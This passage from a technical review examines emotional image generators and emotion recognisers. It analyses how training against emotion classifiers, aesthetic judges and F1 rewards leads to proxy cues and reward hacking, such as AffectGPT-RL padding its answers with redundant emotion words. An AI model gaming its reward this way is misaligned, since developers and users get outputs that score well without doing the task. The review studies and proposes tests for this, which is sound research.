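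Not every label is emotional, so a classifier decides how much each one counts. It estimates how probable the emotion is for every picture with a given label, and the average of these probabilities, $a$, sets the balance between the two losses:

$$\text{total loss}=(1-a)\times\text{denoising loss}+a\times\text{attribute loss}$$

If the classifier gave cemetery pictures an average probability of 0.7 for sadness, the attribute loss would get 70% of the weight for a sad cemetery picture. If tree pictures averaged 0.15, the attribute loss would get 15% for a sad tree picture. The model therefore learns to depict sadness largely through cemeteries and similar subjects, as Yang and colleagues intended.

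EmoGen's emotion accuracy was 65.75% without the attribute loss, 74.88% with the attribute loss but without the classifier's weights, and 76.25% with both. Stable Diffusion by itself scored 70.77%. Fourteen people viewed EmoGen's pictures and chose the intended emotion 82.14% of the time, and in 88.39% of answers they attributed the feeling mainly to the content. (Both percentages fit a total of 112 answers, one per person and emotion.) So typical subjects seem to produce the feeling when the system can choose them. Yang and colleagues also warn that emotion accuracy may not be enough, because the rival methods scored nearly as well with pictures that didn't match people's sense of the emotion.

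However, the labels are crude. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that white and red roses are both labelled "rose", though a white one may evoke sadness and a red one amusement. The supplement to *EmoEdit* (2025), an image editor built partly by the same researchers, shows a sad picture whose only object label is "Flower". According to *CoEmoGen* (2025), some EmoSet pictures have no attribute labels, which limits the variety of the training data.

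### An angry dog

Generating a subject typical of an emotion doesn't help a user who has asked for a different subject. In *Emotion-Director*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) call EmoGen's approach a semantic shortcut. To illustrate it, they used one prompt about a dog to generate ten pictures for each of the eight emotions, apparently with EmoGen. Only 31 of the 80 pictures (38.75%) both contained a dog and conveyed the requested emotion. Dogs are among the subjects EmoGen associates with amusement and contentment, and the model did better on those emotions than on anger or awe.

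This example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. With 80 pictures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 49%, and other prompts might give quite different results. The figure also doesn't separate pictures without a dog from pictures without the emotion.

EmoGen learned the shortcut from labelled pictures, not from a reward or preference training, and its loss explicitly favours matching emotions to subjects. The shortcut is still much like a proxy feature, because cemeteries correlate with sadness in the training data and a model can draw one without making the requested dog look any sadder. Preference training appears only as part of Jia and colleagues' remedy.

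A simpler remedy is to have a language model rewrite the prompt to express the emotion. Jia and colleagues found that this often adds phrases that nobody can draw, such as "silly joy" or "a pungent smell", and they call this an expressive shortcut. They had Qwen2.5 rewrite the dog prompt ten times for each emotion, then generated four pictures from each version with SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The CLIP score fell from 35 for the original prompt to 31 for the rewritten ones. Some of this drop may be due to the longer prompts, which give a picture more to match.

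Dang, He and colleagues (2025), in *EmotiCrafter*, tried to control emotion with two numbers instead, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). They had GPT-4 describe 39,843 pictures twice, once neutrally and once emotionally, with emphasis on features such as colour, lighting and texture. According to the supplement, the instructions for the emotional description also mention facial expressions and symbols. They then trained a network to turn the text features of the neutral description into those of the emotional one, with the difference between the two exaggerated by half.

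EmotiCrafter barely improved on ordinary prompt rewriting. On a scale from −3 to 3, its average error was 1.510 for valence and 1.828 for arousal, compared with 1.517 and 1.860 when GPT-4 rewrote the prompt for SDXL. Its CLIP score was lower, at 23.1 compared with 25.9. In *EmoScene*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested it on 132 neutral prompts. The correlation between requested and measured values was 0.701 for valence but only 0.138 for arousal.

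### Prettier pictures with weaker emotions

Training for beauty can make the problem worse. The evidence comes from step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO, which is unrelated to SRPO). Liang, Yuan and colleagues designed SPO to improve fine visual detail (*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, 2024). At a given point in denoising, the generator makes four slightly different continuations of the same noisy picture. A version of PickScore adapted to noisy pictures selects the best and the worst, DPO trains the generator on that pair, and the process continues from one of the four, chosen at random. The four share most of their layout, so the selection depends on detail.

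SPO worked well for its intended purpose. SDXL's score on the LAION aesthetic predictor rose from 5.95 to 6.36, and people found the pictures more appealing than those from ordinary diffusion DPO in 58% of comparisons. The model's GenEval score also rose slightly, from 53.4 to 55.2, so it did not start leaving out requested objects.

Jia and colleagues then compared SPO with other training methods on emotional pictures, and every method started from SDXL. "Rewritten" refers to prompts from their rewriting system, and the expert score is a rating of emotion by 11 experts.

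| Training | HPSv2, original prompts | Emo-A, original prompts | Emo-A, rewritten prompts | Expert score, original prompts | Expert score, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SDXL) | 27.91 | 46.1 | 55.8 | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 28.06 | 49.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| Diffusion DPO | 28.13 | 52.3 | 59.5 | 64.5 | 70.4 |
| SPO | 31.08 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 55.8 | 62.4 |
| Emotion-Director | 28.05 | 58.9 | 64.6 | – | 78.9 |

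SPO has by far the highest HPSv2 score and the lowest emotion accuracy. This is reward exploitation for a developer who wants emotional pictures, though one who only wants beauty might not care.

Comparing SPO with ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 49.8, exaggerates the harm. Jia and colleagues say they trained all the methods on the same dataset, but SPO uses only the prompts and makes its own pairs during training. Unless they retrained its judge on their emotional pictures, which they don't describe doing, SPO never learned which pictures conveyed the emotion well. Untrained SDXL is a fairer comparison, and SPO's emotion accuracy is 7.5 points below it with the original prompts and 15.6 points below it with the rewritten ones.

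Rewriting the prompt raised emotion accuracy by 9.7 points for untrained SDXL but by only 1.6 for SPO, so SPO seems to lose most of the emotional cues that the new wording adds. The experts' score for SPO rose by 6.6 points, which suggests that the classifier missed some of the improvement.

Vivid colour may be part of the reason. Liang and colleagues note that SPO gives pictures richer textures and more vibrant colours, and in He and colleagues' data, sad pictures are less saturated than other pictures of similar scenes. A judge that rewards vivid detail whatever the prompt would make sad scenes, such as funerals, brighter too. Jia and colleagues don't break the results down by emotion, so it isn't known whether SPO did worst on sadness.

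### Prompting with pictures as well as words

Emotion-Director's generator takes a text prompt and a visual prompt made of image vectors. The image vectors come from a bank that Jia and colleagues built from captioned emotional images. For each emotion, they clustered the captions by their CLIP vectors, then averaged the image vectors within each cluster. The image vectors came from DINOv3, an image network trained without captions.

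When a user asks for an angry dog, the program compares the prompt's CLIP vector with the stored captions for anger. It takes the picture vectors from the closest clusters, perhaps growling animals first and then storms.

The generator reads both prompts through cross-attention, the part of the network in which each region of the picture draws on relevant parts of the prompt. The original attention layer handles the words. A second branch, with small add-on matrices, handles the picture vectors, and the network adds the two results:

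$$\text{output}=\mathrm{Attention}(X,\text{text})+\mathrm{Attention}(X,\text{picture vectors})$$

Here $X$ is the network's current representation of the picture. The picture vectors begin as averages of real pictures, but training adjusts them along with the second branch, so they can drift towards whatever lowers the loss.

Jia and colleagues describe this as guidance beyond semantics, meaning beyond subject matter, but that is doubtful because DINO vectors carry a lot of information about subjects. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (Zhan, Gu and Fang, 2026) uses the similarity of such vectors to check that an edited picture has kept its original content. The vectors for angry pictures probably include the storms and bared teeth as well as the lighting.

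### The diffusion DPO loss and the extra term

Written out for a chosen picture $x^+$ and a rejected picture $x^-$, the DPO loss introduced at the beginning is

$$-\log s\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+|c)}{p_{0}(x^+|c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-|c)}{p_{0}(x^-|c)}\right),\qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A diffusion model can reach the same picture by many denoising paths, which makes these probabilities impractical to compute. The diffusion version instead uses the squared error from ordinary denoising training, because each step is a draw from a bell curve and a smaller error corresponds to a higher probability:

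$$e_\theta(x,c)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

With $e_0$ for the base model's error, the loss becomes

$$-\log s\!\left(-\beta T\omega\Big[\big(e_\theta(x^+,c)-e_0(x^+,c)\big)-\big(e_\theta(x^-,c)-e_0(x^-,c)\big)\Big]\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\omega$ a weight that depends on the noise level.

Suppose the base model has an error of 0.10 on both pictures and $\beta T\omega$ is 100. At the start of training, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the error on the chosen picture falls to 0.08 and the error on the rejected one rises to 0.11, the bracket is −0.03 and the loss falls to 0.05. The loss would fall by the same amount if the errors rose to 0.11 and 0.14, even though the model would be worse at both pictures. Krea's developers found the same weakness when using DPO.

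This loss compares two pictures that may differ in many ways besides emotion. Jia and colleagues add a term that uses only the chosen picture and compares two prompts for it:

$$-\log s\!\left(-\beta T\omega\big[e_\theta(x^+,c)-e_\theta(x^+,c_n)\big]\right)$$

The negative prompt $c_n$ has the same words as $c$, but its picture vectors come from a different, randomly chosen emotion. For a picture of an angry dog, the network should denoise better with the vectors for anger than with those for, say, contentment. If the network ignores the picture vectors, both errors are equal and the term stays at 0.69. An error of 0.08 with anger and 0.09 with contentment would lower the term to 0.31.

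The words are identical, so the model can't lower this term by associating dogs with contentment. SRPO uses a similar idea when it scores one picture under two descriptions. But the model can still lower the term using any feature that separates the two sets of picture vectors, whether or not that feature causes the feeling. For example, if the bank's angry pictures are darker than its contented ones, the model can learn to match darkness to anger.

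The term also does not compare the network with the base model, so a network could lower it by getting worse at denoising with the wrong vectors. It can do this only to a limited extent, because the vectors for contentment are the right ones whenever the chosen picture conveys contentment.

### Rewriting prompts around things one can see

Emotion-Director uses a group of language model agents to rewrite the prompt. Three of them first list the visible things in the prompt, such as people, animals and landscapes. Three more, each with a randomly assigned age, gender and profession, explain how those things could cause the requested emotion. The system then rewrites the prompt, keeping everything in the original, and checks the result.

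The checks cover consistency with the original prompt, logical coherence and emotion. The system also makes four pictures with SDXL and rejects the new prompt if their average CLIP score is too low. After three failed attempts, it discards the original prompt. Jia and colleagues produced about 80,000 prompts this way and used them to train a single Qwen2.5 model to do the rewriting.

One original prompt describes a boat crossing the sea under a vast sky. To convey sadness, the full system describes the boat as small, worn-out and alone. When the researchers left out the step that lists visible things, the system wrote that the boat carried "an indescribable sadness". The worn-out boat is clearly better for an image generator. It is also a typical sad object, much like those EmoGen relied on, but here the added details keep the requested boat.

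In a separate test of the rewritten text, the full system's prompts scored 87.75 for emotion, compared with 78.13 for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model and 82.25 for GPT-4o. The full system's prompts were also less abstract than the ordinary Qwen2.5's, scoring 0.633 against 0.710 on a measure based on a word list.

### How Jia and colleagues chose the preference pairs

The training pictures also came from generators. Jia and colleagues selected just over 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts, and rewrote each one eight times, once for each emotion. Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX together generated 16 candidate pictures for each rewritten prompt, about 1.3 million in all.

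Automatic scorers rated the candidate pictures for aesthetics, agreement with the text and human preference (using ImageReward). An emotion classifier and GPT-4o filtered out pictures with the wrong emotion, and 11 experts scored the rest. In each pair, the chosen picture had to beat the rejected one on every measure, and by at least 0.2 on emotion. This left 20,848 pairs.

The strict filter keeps out pictures that are emotional but badly made, but it also removes every pair in which emotion and beauty conflict. A convincing picture of rotting food may have a lower aesthetic score than a tamer one. Neither picture then beats the other on every measure, so the filter discards the pair. As a result, the generator is never trained on an example in which the more disgusting picture is preferred despite being uglier.

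The chosen pictures may also have other things in common. If FLUX's pictures usually beat those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all four measures, some of the training teaches SDXL to imitate FLUX's finish rather than to convey emotion. Jia and colleagues could have checked this by using pairs from a single generator.

### What each part contributes

The full system reached an emotion accuracy of 64.6, against 46.1 for SDXL. Jia and colleagues removed parts of it in turn:

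| Version | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 64.6 |
| Without the negative prompt | 62.6 |
| Without listing visible things | 61.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning instead of DPO | 60.4 |
| Without picture vectors | 59.5 |
| One language model instead of several agents | 59.5 |
| Without any rewriting | 58.9 |
| Rewriting only, with untrained SDXL | 55.8 |
| Untrained SDXL | 46.1 |

Rewriting alone adds 9.7 points and the trained generator alone adds 12.8, but together they add only 18.5, so they must supply some of the same cues. The negative prompt's contribution is the least certain. Jia and colleagues evaluated the systems on 2,000 prompts. If they made one picture per prompt, each figure would have a margin of error of about two points, as large as the gain from the negative prompt. If they made a picture for every prompt in every emotion, the margin would be well under one point.

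The version without picture vectors can't use the negative prompt either, so it is the same as diffusion DPO with rewritten prompts. The experts gave that model 70.4 and the full system 78.9, a gap of 8.5 points, compared with 5.1 on emotion accuracy. This is the best evidence that the picture vectors add something people can see, since a change that only exploited the classifier would not have raised the experts' score.

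Emotion-Director's improvement over EmoGen looks smaller when people judge the images. In a comparison that used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for both systems, Emotion-Director led by 54.1 to 47.9 on emotion accuracy but by only 66.1 to 63.5 on the expert score. EmoGen's emotion accuracy was 76.25 in its own tests, where it could choose the subject. Part of the drop to 47.9 may come from a different classifier, but much of it is probably because EmoGen had to follow the prompt's subject.

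EmotiCrafter had an emotion accuracy of 55.7 with the rewritten prompts, almost the same as untrained SDXL with those prompts. In this test, EmotiCrafter's control of valence and arousal added nothing that the classifier could detect.

### The same judges before and after training

Eleven experts scored the training pictures and 11 experts scored the results. Jia and colleagues don't say whether these were the same people, or whether the classifier that measured emotion accuracy was also the one that filtered the data. They did use ImageReward both to filter the data and to evaluate the results, so Emotion-Director's high score on it, 0.914 against 0.635 for SDXL, is partly a result of choosing training pictures with high ImageReward scores.

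If the same experts judged both the training pairs and the final results, any quirks in their taste would have passed into the pairs and then raised the final scores. This would favour Emotion-Director over EmoGen and EmotiCrafter, which did not use those pairs. The bias matters less in the comparison with diffusion DPO, which learned from the same pairs, although whichever method learns them more thoroughly will also pick up more of the quirks.

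In *Make Me Happier*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one emotion classifier and used it both to build and to evaluate EmoEditor, an image editor that Jia and colleagues used as a baseline. The classifier filtered part of the training data. When a user requests an edit, EmoEditor makes up to 30 attempts and stops at the first one the classifier accepts. The same classifier also evaluated the finished pictures, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour their system.

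According to the classifier, 50.2% of EmoEditor's pictures matched the target emotion, compared with 2.5% to 34.4% for five rival methods. When the classifier wasn't used to choose pictures, only 5.1% of EmoEditor's matched. People comparing two pictures said EmoEditor's evoked the emotion more strongly than a rival's 56% of the time, where 50% is chance.

One can estimate what that percentage would have been if people had agreed with the classifier. The rivals averaged 13.4%. If people always chose a picture that matched the emotion over one that didn't, and guessed otherwise, EmoEditor would have won

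$$0.5+\frac{0.502-0.134}{2}=0.68$$

or 68% of comparisons. The actual lead over chance was 6 points instead of 18. People can also disagree about which of two successful pictures is stronger, so the calculation is rough, but much of the classifier's verdict evidently did not carry over to viewers.

### Can darkness or lightning make someone angry?

Emotion-Director uses its picture vectors to adjust a picture's brightness and add typical elements, such as lightning for anger. Jia and colleagues count this as a success, and the requested dog does stay in the picture. But lightning is itself a familiar subject associated with anger, so the system may have moved the shortcut from the main subject to the background.

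Such a cue is a proxy when it lets viewers recognise the intended emotion without feeling it. *EEmo-Logic* (2026), a study of emotions that images evoke, separates feelings that come directly from visible things, such as a facial expression or a colour scheme, from those that come through the viewer's associations. Lightning presumably suggests anger by association, which can make viewers feel the emotion or only recognise it. A picture of lightning over a dog might make them afraid or awestruck and still score highly for anger.

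People can associate a colour with an emotion without seeing the colour. In *Feeling Blue or Seeing Red?*, Jonauskaite, Parraga and colleagues (2020) had people link 12 colours with 20 emotions. Some saw patches of colour and others only read the colours' names, but their answers were very similar, with a correlation of 0.82. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (2021), a related group compared 64 colour-blind men with 66 others. The two groups' associations correlated at 0.80 even for patches, which the colour-blind men must have seen differently. People apparently know which emotions colours are supposed to represent, but these studies did not test whether the colours changed anyone's mood.

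The associations between colours and emotions are also loose. In its summary of earlier work, *What Color Is Your Anger?* calls the link between red and anger the strongest for any single emotion, but people also associate red with love and embarrassment. Some studies link blue with sadness, and others link it with calmness.

He et al. measured how brightness and saturation vary with emotion in EmoScene, a dataset of 1.2 million real images. Two vision-language models labelled the images, and people checked some of the labels. Fearful pictures might be dark only because many show forests, so the researchers compared each picture with others of the same kind of scene from the same source. The table gives the average difference, measured in standard deviations.

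| Emotion | Brightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| Sadness | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| Anger | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Disgust | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Excitement | −0.01 | +0.17 |
| Awe | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| Contentment | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| Amusement | +0.22 | +0.12 |

Darkness is a reasonable cue for fear, a weaker one for sadness and nearly useless for anger. Across all the pictures, brightness correlates with pleasantness at only 0.18, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation. He and colleagues show fireworks, a night sky and a candle-lit dinner as examples of dark pictures with pleasant labels. Models proposed the labels, and a model that associates darkness with fear would strengthen the correlation between the two.

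In another experiment, He and colleagues added control over brightness and saturation to a generator similar to EmoGen. Emotion accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.75% on 400 pictures. The classifier probably responds to these features, but the gain could be due to chance with so few pictures. The researchers also did not ask people to judge this change on its own.

The editing experiments come closer to testing causes because they start from a fixed picture. Lin and colleagues tested a method that only transferred colours, and it matched the target emotion in 6.9% of tests. They note that darkening a scene may easily evoke fear, but brightening a forest fire does not make it amusing. Colour seems to strengthen a feeling that the scene already allows, and seldom creates one that conflicts with it.

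Even the scene doesn't determine what viewers feel when they can interpret it in different ways. Zhan and colleagues describe an example from psychology of women crying outside a church. Viewers take the tears for grief if they assume a funeral and for joy if they assume a wedding. In the original study, people who reinterpreted unpleasant photographs felt less bad, although the photographs hadn't changed. So a visual cue can be a real cause of feeling in one situation and have no effect, or the opposite effect, in another.

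The test suggested earlier for saturation could be adapted to Emotion-Director's cues. A researcher could take its angry pictures, restore the original brightness in one copy of each, and paint out the lightning in another. One group of people would say what they feel, and another would say what emotion they think the picture is meant to convey. The lightning is a proxy if removing it makes the second group less likely to answer "anger" and lowers the classifier's accuracy, but leaves the first group just as angry. If the first group also becomes less angry, the lightning is a cause of the feeling, at least in those scenes.

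A cue that evokes the right feeling can still be wrong for a particular prompt. If someone asks for an angry picture of a dog on a sunny beach, a thunderstorm would contradict the request, even if thunderstorms make people angry.

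## Emotion predictors used as rewards

Emotion-Director used an emotion classifier only to choose its training images. Other systems use an emotion predictor's output as the reward itself, so training can directly reinforce any cue that the predictor overrates.

### Valence and arousal as targets

*EmoFeedback²* (Jia, Shu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from Emotion-Director's) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to produce pictures with a requested valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity). EmotiCrafter used the same two measures; *EmoFeedback²* scores each from 1 to 9. Excitement is high on both, contentment has high valence but low arousal, and sadness is usually low on both. Anger and fear both have low valence and high arousal, so a frightening picture can match the scores requested for anger.

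The scorer is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that Jia and colleagues fine-tuned with GRPO. They rewarded it when its two numbers came within 0.7 of a picture's labels and when it named the correct one of eight emotions. Its instructions are to consider the weather, light, background objects and facial expression.

To train the generator, the program makes eight pictures for each prompt and has the scorer estimate their valence and arousal. Pictures closer to the target get a higher reward, and GRPO compares the eight rewards in the usual way. In this invented group of four, the target is a valence of 7.5 and an arousal of 6, and the reward is simply minus the total distance:

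| Picture | Predicted valence | Predicted arousal | Distance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim street, neutral face | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | −1.60 |
| Dim street, smile | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sunny street, neutral face | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Sunny street with balloons, neutral face | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.07 |

Training would favour sunshine and balloons over the smile. If viewers found the smile more cheering, the scenery would be a proxy.

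The scorer's labels are a weak point. EmoSet gives each photo an emotion category but no valence or arousal. Jia and colleagues took typical values for each category from a list of rated English words, then drew a random pair for each photo from a bell curve around them. Two equally peaceful lakes could get valences of 6 and 8 by chance. If the curve for contentment had a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, the best guess for every contented photo would be 7, which would be within 0.7 of the label only about half the time. The scorer can learn from these labels which values go with each category, but not which of two contented pictures is more pleasant, so any finer judgement has to come from Qwen2.5-VL's earlier training.

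### Feedback in words

The second kind of feedback happens while someone is using the system and doesn't change the generator's weights. The vision-language model examines eight pictures, compares the one closest to the target with the one furthest from it, and rewrites the prompt. The system can repeat this up to three times. In one example, one rewrite added a swirling inferno and a dark, smoky night sky to the prompt "Person walks away from large, intense fire", and the next added a fiery glow.

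The instructions require each new prompt to be richer than the original while keeping its core meaning. They suggest changes to lighting, weather, colour, characters and objects. This makes the emotion easier to draw, but also makes the system more likely to keep adding cues.

### How much EmoFeedback² gained

Jia and colleagues evaluated the results with a CLIP-based predictor that was separate from the reward model. They also showed 20 people 30 sets of five pictures and asked which picture in each set best conveyed the target emotion.

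| System | Valence error | Arousal error | Chosen by people, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmotiCrafter | 0.700 | 1.011 | 2.0 |
| EmoEdit | 0.545 | 0.927 | 4.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.700 | 0.852 | 21.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.552 | 0.753 | 18.3 |
| EmoFeedback² | 0.521 | 0.710 | 53.8 |

The lead over Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is only 0.03 for valence and 0.04 for arousal, on a scale that spans eight points. This is partly because each prompt describes a photo and the target comes from that photo's own emotion category, so a generator that ignores the target can still land close to it. The test would be harder if the target emotion conflicted with the content of the prompt, such as a cheerful target for a graveyard.

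The lead was much larger on EMOTIC, a dataset whose labels describe the feelings of the people in each photo. The valence error was 0.849, compared with 1.131 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and the arousal error was 0.669, compared with 1.300.

People also preferred EmoFeedback² far more strongly than the small differences in the first test would suggest. EmoEditor showed the opposite pattern, with a large improvement according to its classifier but a small one according to people. The votes are good evidence that EmoFeedback² conveys emotion better than its rivals, but they don't show that the reward training was responsible, because the system also rewrites its prompts. Jia and colleagues compare the two kinds of feedback only through sample pictures. People were also asked what a picture conveys, so a familiar cue could win votes without making anyone feel the emotion.

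### When the judge is related to the scorer

A separate predictor is better for evaluation than the scorer used in training, but it can share the scorer's mistakes, especially if both learned from similar labels. Suppose training raises the scorer's rating of emotional fit by 1 point, of which 0.2 is a real improvement and 0.8 comes from overrated cues. A second model that overrates those cues 70% as much would show a gain of $0.2+0.7\times0.8=0.76$, although viewers would notice only the 0.2.

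To check the labels, Jia and colleagues had eight experts rate the 1,000 test photos. When these ratings replaced the word-based values, the valence error rose from 0.521 to 0.781 and the arousal error from 0.710 to 1.310. Jia and colleagues call the errors comparable, but the arousal error nearly doubled. They also found that the two sets of ratings had similar distributions once each was sorted from lowest to highest. But sorting discards which rating belongs to which photo, so the sorted sets could match perfectly even if the ratings differed for every photo.

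Their comparison of scorers may contain a sign of exploitation:

| Scorer | Valence error | Arousal error |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, as used | 0.521 | 0.710 |
| 7B model, not trained to name emotions | 0.579 | 0.812 |
| 7B model, trained with a continuous reward | 0.819 | 0.896 |
| 3B model | 0.628 | 1.217 |
| 7B model, trained only to name emotions | 1.445 | 2.073 |

Jia and colleagues present these figures as a test of how accurately each scorer judges emotion. However, the top row is identical to the main results, so the errors seem to be those of the generated pictures. If so, training against any of the other four scorers gave worse results than untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. This could happen because the generator exploited a poor scorer or because the scorer gave it useless guidance. The comparison doesn't include the rewards reached during these runs, which would help distinguish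 the two explanations.

Jia and colleagues anticipated one form of exploitation, in which the generator exaggerates emotional cues and distorts the requested content, and they added PickScore as a second reward to prevent it. They give no results without PickScore and no count of distorted pictures, so their evidence doesn't show how serious the problem was or how well PickScore prevented it. It also doesn't show whether the generator relies too much on a cue such as sunlight, which PickScore might well reward too.

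### EmoCtrl's three-part reward

*EmoCtrl* (Yang, Luo and Huang, 2025) addresses a weakness of EmoGen, which often lost the requested subject. It learns two vectors for each of the eight emotions. One helps a language model write an emotional version of the prompt, and the other adjusts the text features that the image generator receives. The training data leave out subjects with an obvious emotional meaning, such as ghosts and Christmas trees.

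The first version, which had no reward training, generated 608 test pictures, one for each of 76 descriptions in each of the eight emotions. Its emotion accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 45.2% for EmoGen and 22.4% for SDXL. Both the emotion and the content were right in 45.7% of its pictures, about three times the share for either EmoGen or SDXL.

A revised version added training on a reward that combines the target emotion, its polarity (positive or negative), and PickScore.

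The polarity term can help when no picture has the requested emotion. Suppose a user asks for contentment and gets four pictures classified as awe, amusement, sadness and fear. A reward that only checks for contentment treats all four alike, while polarity favours awe and amusement because they are also positive. But polarity is a coarse target, and a generator could probably reach it with a bright sky. In sample cityscapes from the first version, positive emotions already came with sunrises, rainbows and hot-air balloons, and negative ones with shadows and mist.

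PickScore should discourage pictures that score well on the emotion terms but look bad or ignore the prompt. It may also discourage pictures that convey disgust or sadness. SPO, which relied on a version of PickScore, lowered SDXL's emotion accuracy.

Emotion accuracy was 64.64% both with and without the reward training, which fits 393 of the 608 pictures in each case. With so few pictures, a real change of two or three points could go unnoticed. A classifier trained on EmoSet measured the accuracy, and Yang and colleagues don't specify whether it also supplied the reward. If it did, the unchanged accuracy is surprising, since training on a measure normally raises it. Either way, there is no gain that exploitation might explain. We can't tell from emotion accuracy whether training exploited polarity or PickScore instead.

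In a study of EmoCtrl's first version, 60 people compared it with SDXL, EmoGen and textual inversion. EmoCtrl won 93.0% of the votes for evoking the emotion and 93.8% for matching the content. The content figure is suspicious because SDXL got only 1.1% of those votes, although by the automatic measure it kept the requested content in 75.2% of its pictures, not far below EmoCtrl's 80.8%. People may have voted for the picture they liked best on every question. The study also came before the reward training, so it can't show whether the reward helped.

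### A model that listed too many emotions

The best documented exploit comes from a model that recognises emotions rather than depicting them. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the model to list the emotions of a person in a video clip, without a fixed set of labels. The reward was the standard accuracy measure for this task, and the model learned to produce long lists of redundant emotion words.

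The measure first merges different forms of a word, then synonyms. It then uses an emotion wheel, a diagram that arranges specific emotions around broader ones, to replace each word with its broader group. Duplicates count once. Precision $P$ is the share of the predicted groups that are correct, recall $R$ is the share of the correct groups that the model found, and the score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

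The final score averages the results from five wheels. For a simplified example with one wheel, suppose the correct words are "angry", which belongs to the anger group, and "disappointed", which belongs to the sadness group.

| Predicted words | Groups | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| furious | anger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| furious, angry, mad, irritated | anger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
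| furious, angry, mad, irritated, sad | anger, sadness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| furious, angry, mad, irritated, afraid | anger, fear | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three extra words for anger do not change the reward. Adding "sad" raises it by 0.33, while adding "afraid" lowers it by 0.17, so in this situation guessing a new group raises the expected reward whenever the guess has more than a one in three chance of being right. Near-synonyms may also fall into different groups on different wheels, which is another incentive to include them.

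Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the score when the list has more words ($m$) than the correct answer ($n$):

$$P_1=\frac{1}{m-n+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{n}{m},\qquad P_3=\frac{\log n}{\log m}$$

When there are two correct words, a list of eight keeps 14% of its score under $P_1$, 25% under $P_2$ and 33% under $P_3$. Lian and colleagues describe $P_3$ as the mildest, but if there is only one correct word, the $\log n$ in its formula is zero, so a list of two words loses its entire score.

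| Penalty | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, average of three runs | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | – | Yes |
| $P_1$ | 67.60 | 67.74 | No |
| $P_2$ | 67.79 | 68.05 | No |
| $P_3$ | 68.05 | 68.00 | No |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, with a loss of less than one point. Lian and colleagues recommend $P_2$ or $P_3$ because $P_1$ made the reward deteriorate. They record only whether the lists were too long, not their word counts.

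Accuracy before reinforcement learning was 62.52, so the model trained with $P_3$ kept 5.5 of the 5.9 points that training had added. The long lists therefore added little to accuracy and mainly made the answers slower to produce and harder to read.

The penalty did not always stop the model from using surplus emotional words. In tests that asked only for a positive or negative feeling, the trained model did slightly worse than the original (79.4 against 81.3 on one test), which Lian and colleagues attribute partly to these words.

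*AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, 2025), an earlier paper on the same project, tested several rewards one at a time, and some indirect ones reduced accuracy. One required the emotions in the model's written reasoning to match those in its answer, which a model can achieve by making the same mistake in both. Accuracy fell from 62.52 to 57.55. Another used a multimodal model to judge which reasoning best fitted the video, and accuracy fell to 59.93. Lian suspects reward hacking in these cases, though the judge's errors could also have misled training without being exploited.

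### Testing colour, expression and scene separately

A picture can also accumulate emotional cues, but they are harder to count than words. Penalising the number of cues would be crude because some are worth adding, so a developer needs to know which ones the predictor overrates.

EmoFeedback² comes close to a suitable test with grids of pictures made from the same prompt and starting noise but with different emotional targets. In one grid, a person sitting outside a shop goes from serious to laughing as the target valence and arousal rise. The light also gets brighter and the city more colourful, so the grid can't show which change affected the predictor or would affect a viewer.

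A better experiment would keep the person and pose fixed and change three things independently: muted or vivid colour, a grave or smiling face, and a rainy or sunny scene. This gives eight versions of each picture. The predictor would score them all, and viewers would report how they felt, with each viewer seeing only one version so that the comparison didn't give away the purpose. The effect of vivid colour is the average rating of the four vivid versions minus that of the four muted ones, and the other effects work the same way. Repeating this for a few dozen subjects might give results like these invented ones:

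| Change | Effect on predicted valence | Effect on viewers' reported valence |
|---|---|---|
| Muted to vivid colour | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Grave face to smile | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Rainy to sunny scene | +1.5 | +0.9 |

Here the predictor overestimates the effect of colour sixfold and slightly underestimates the effect of the smile. A generator could raise the predicted valence by 1.2 through colour alone, but viewers would feel a rise of only 0.2. Comparing the eight versions would also show how features interact. For example, vivid colour might make a smiling person look happier but have no such effect on a serious one.

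These results would identify the predictor's biases, but not whether training had exploited them. To find that out, the researcher would generate pictures from the same prompts before and after reward training and measure how much each cue had changed. If colour had become much more vivid while expressions stayed the same, and viewers felt no better, the generator would have exploited the bias. The researcher would also score the eight versions with the separate evaluator to see whether it overrates the same cues and would have missed the problem.

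## Speech: acoustic artefacts for emotion and flat pitch for clarity

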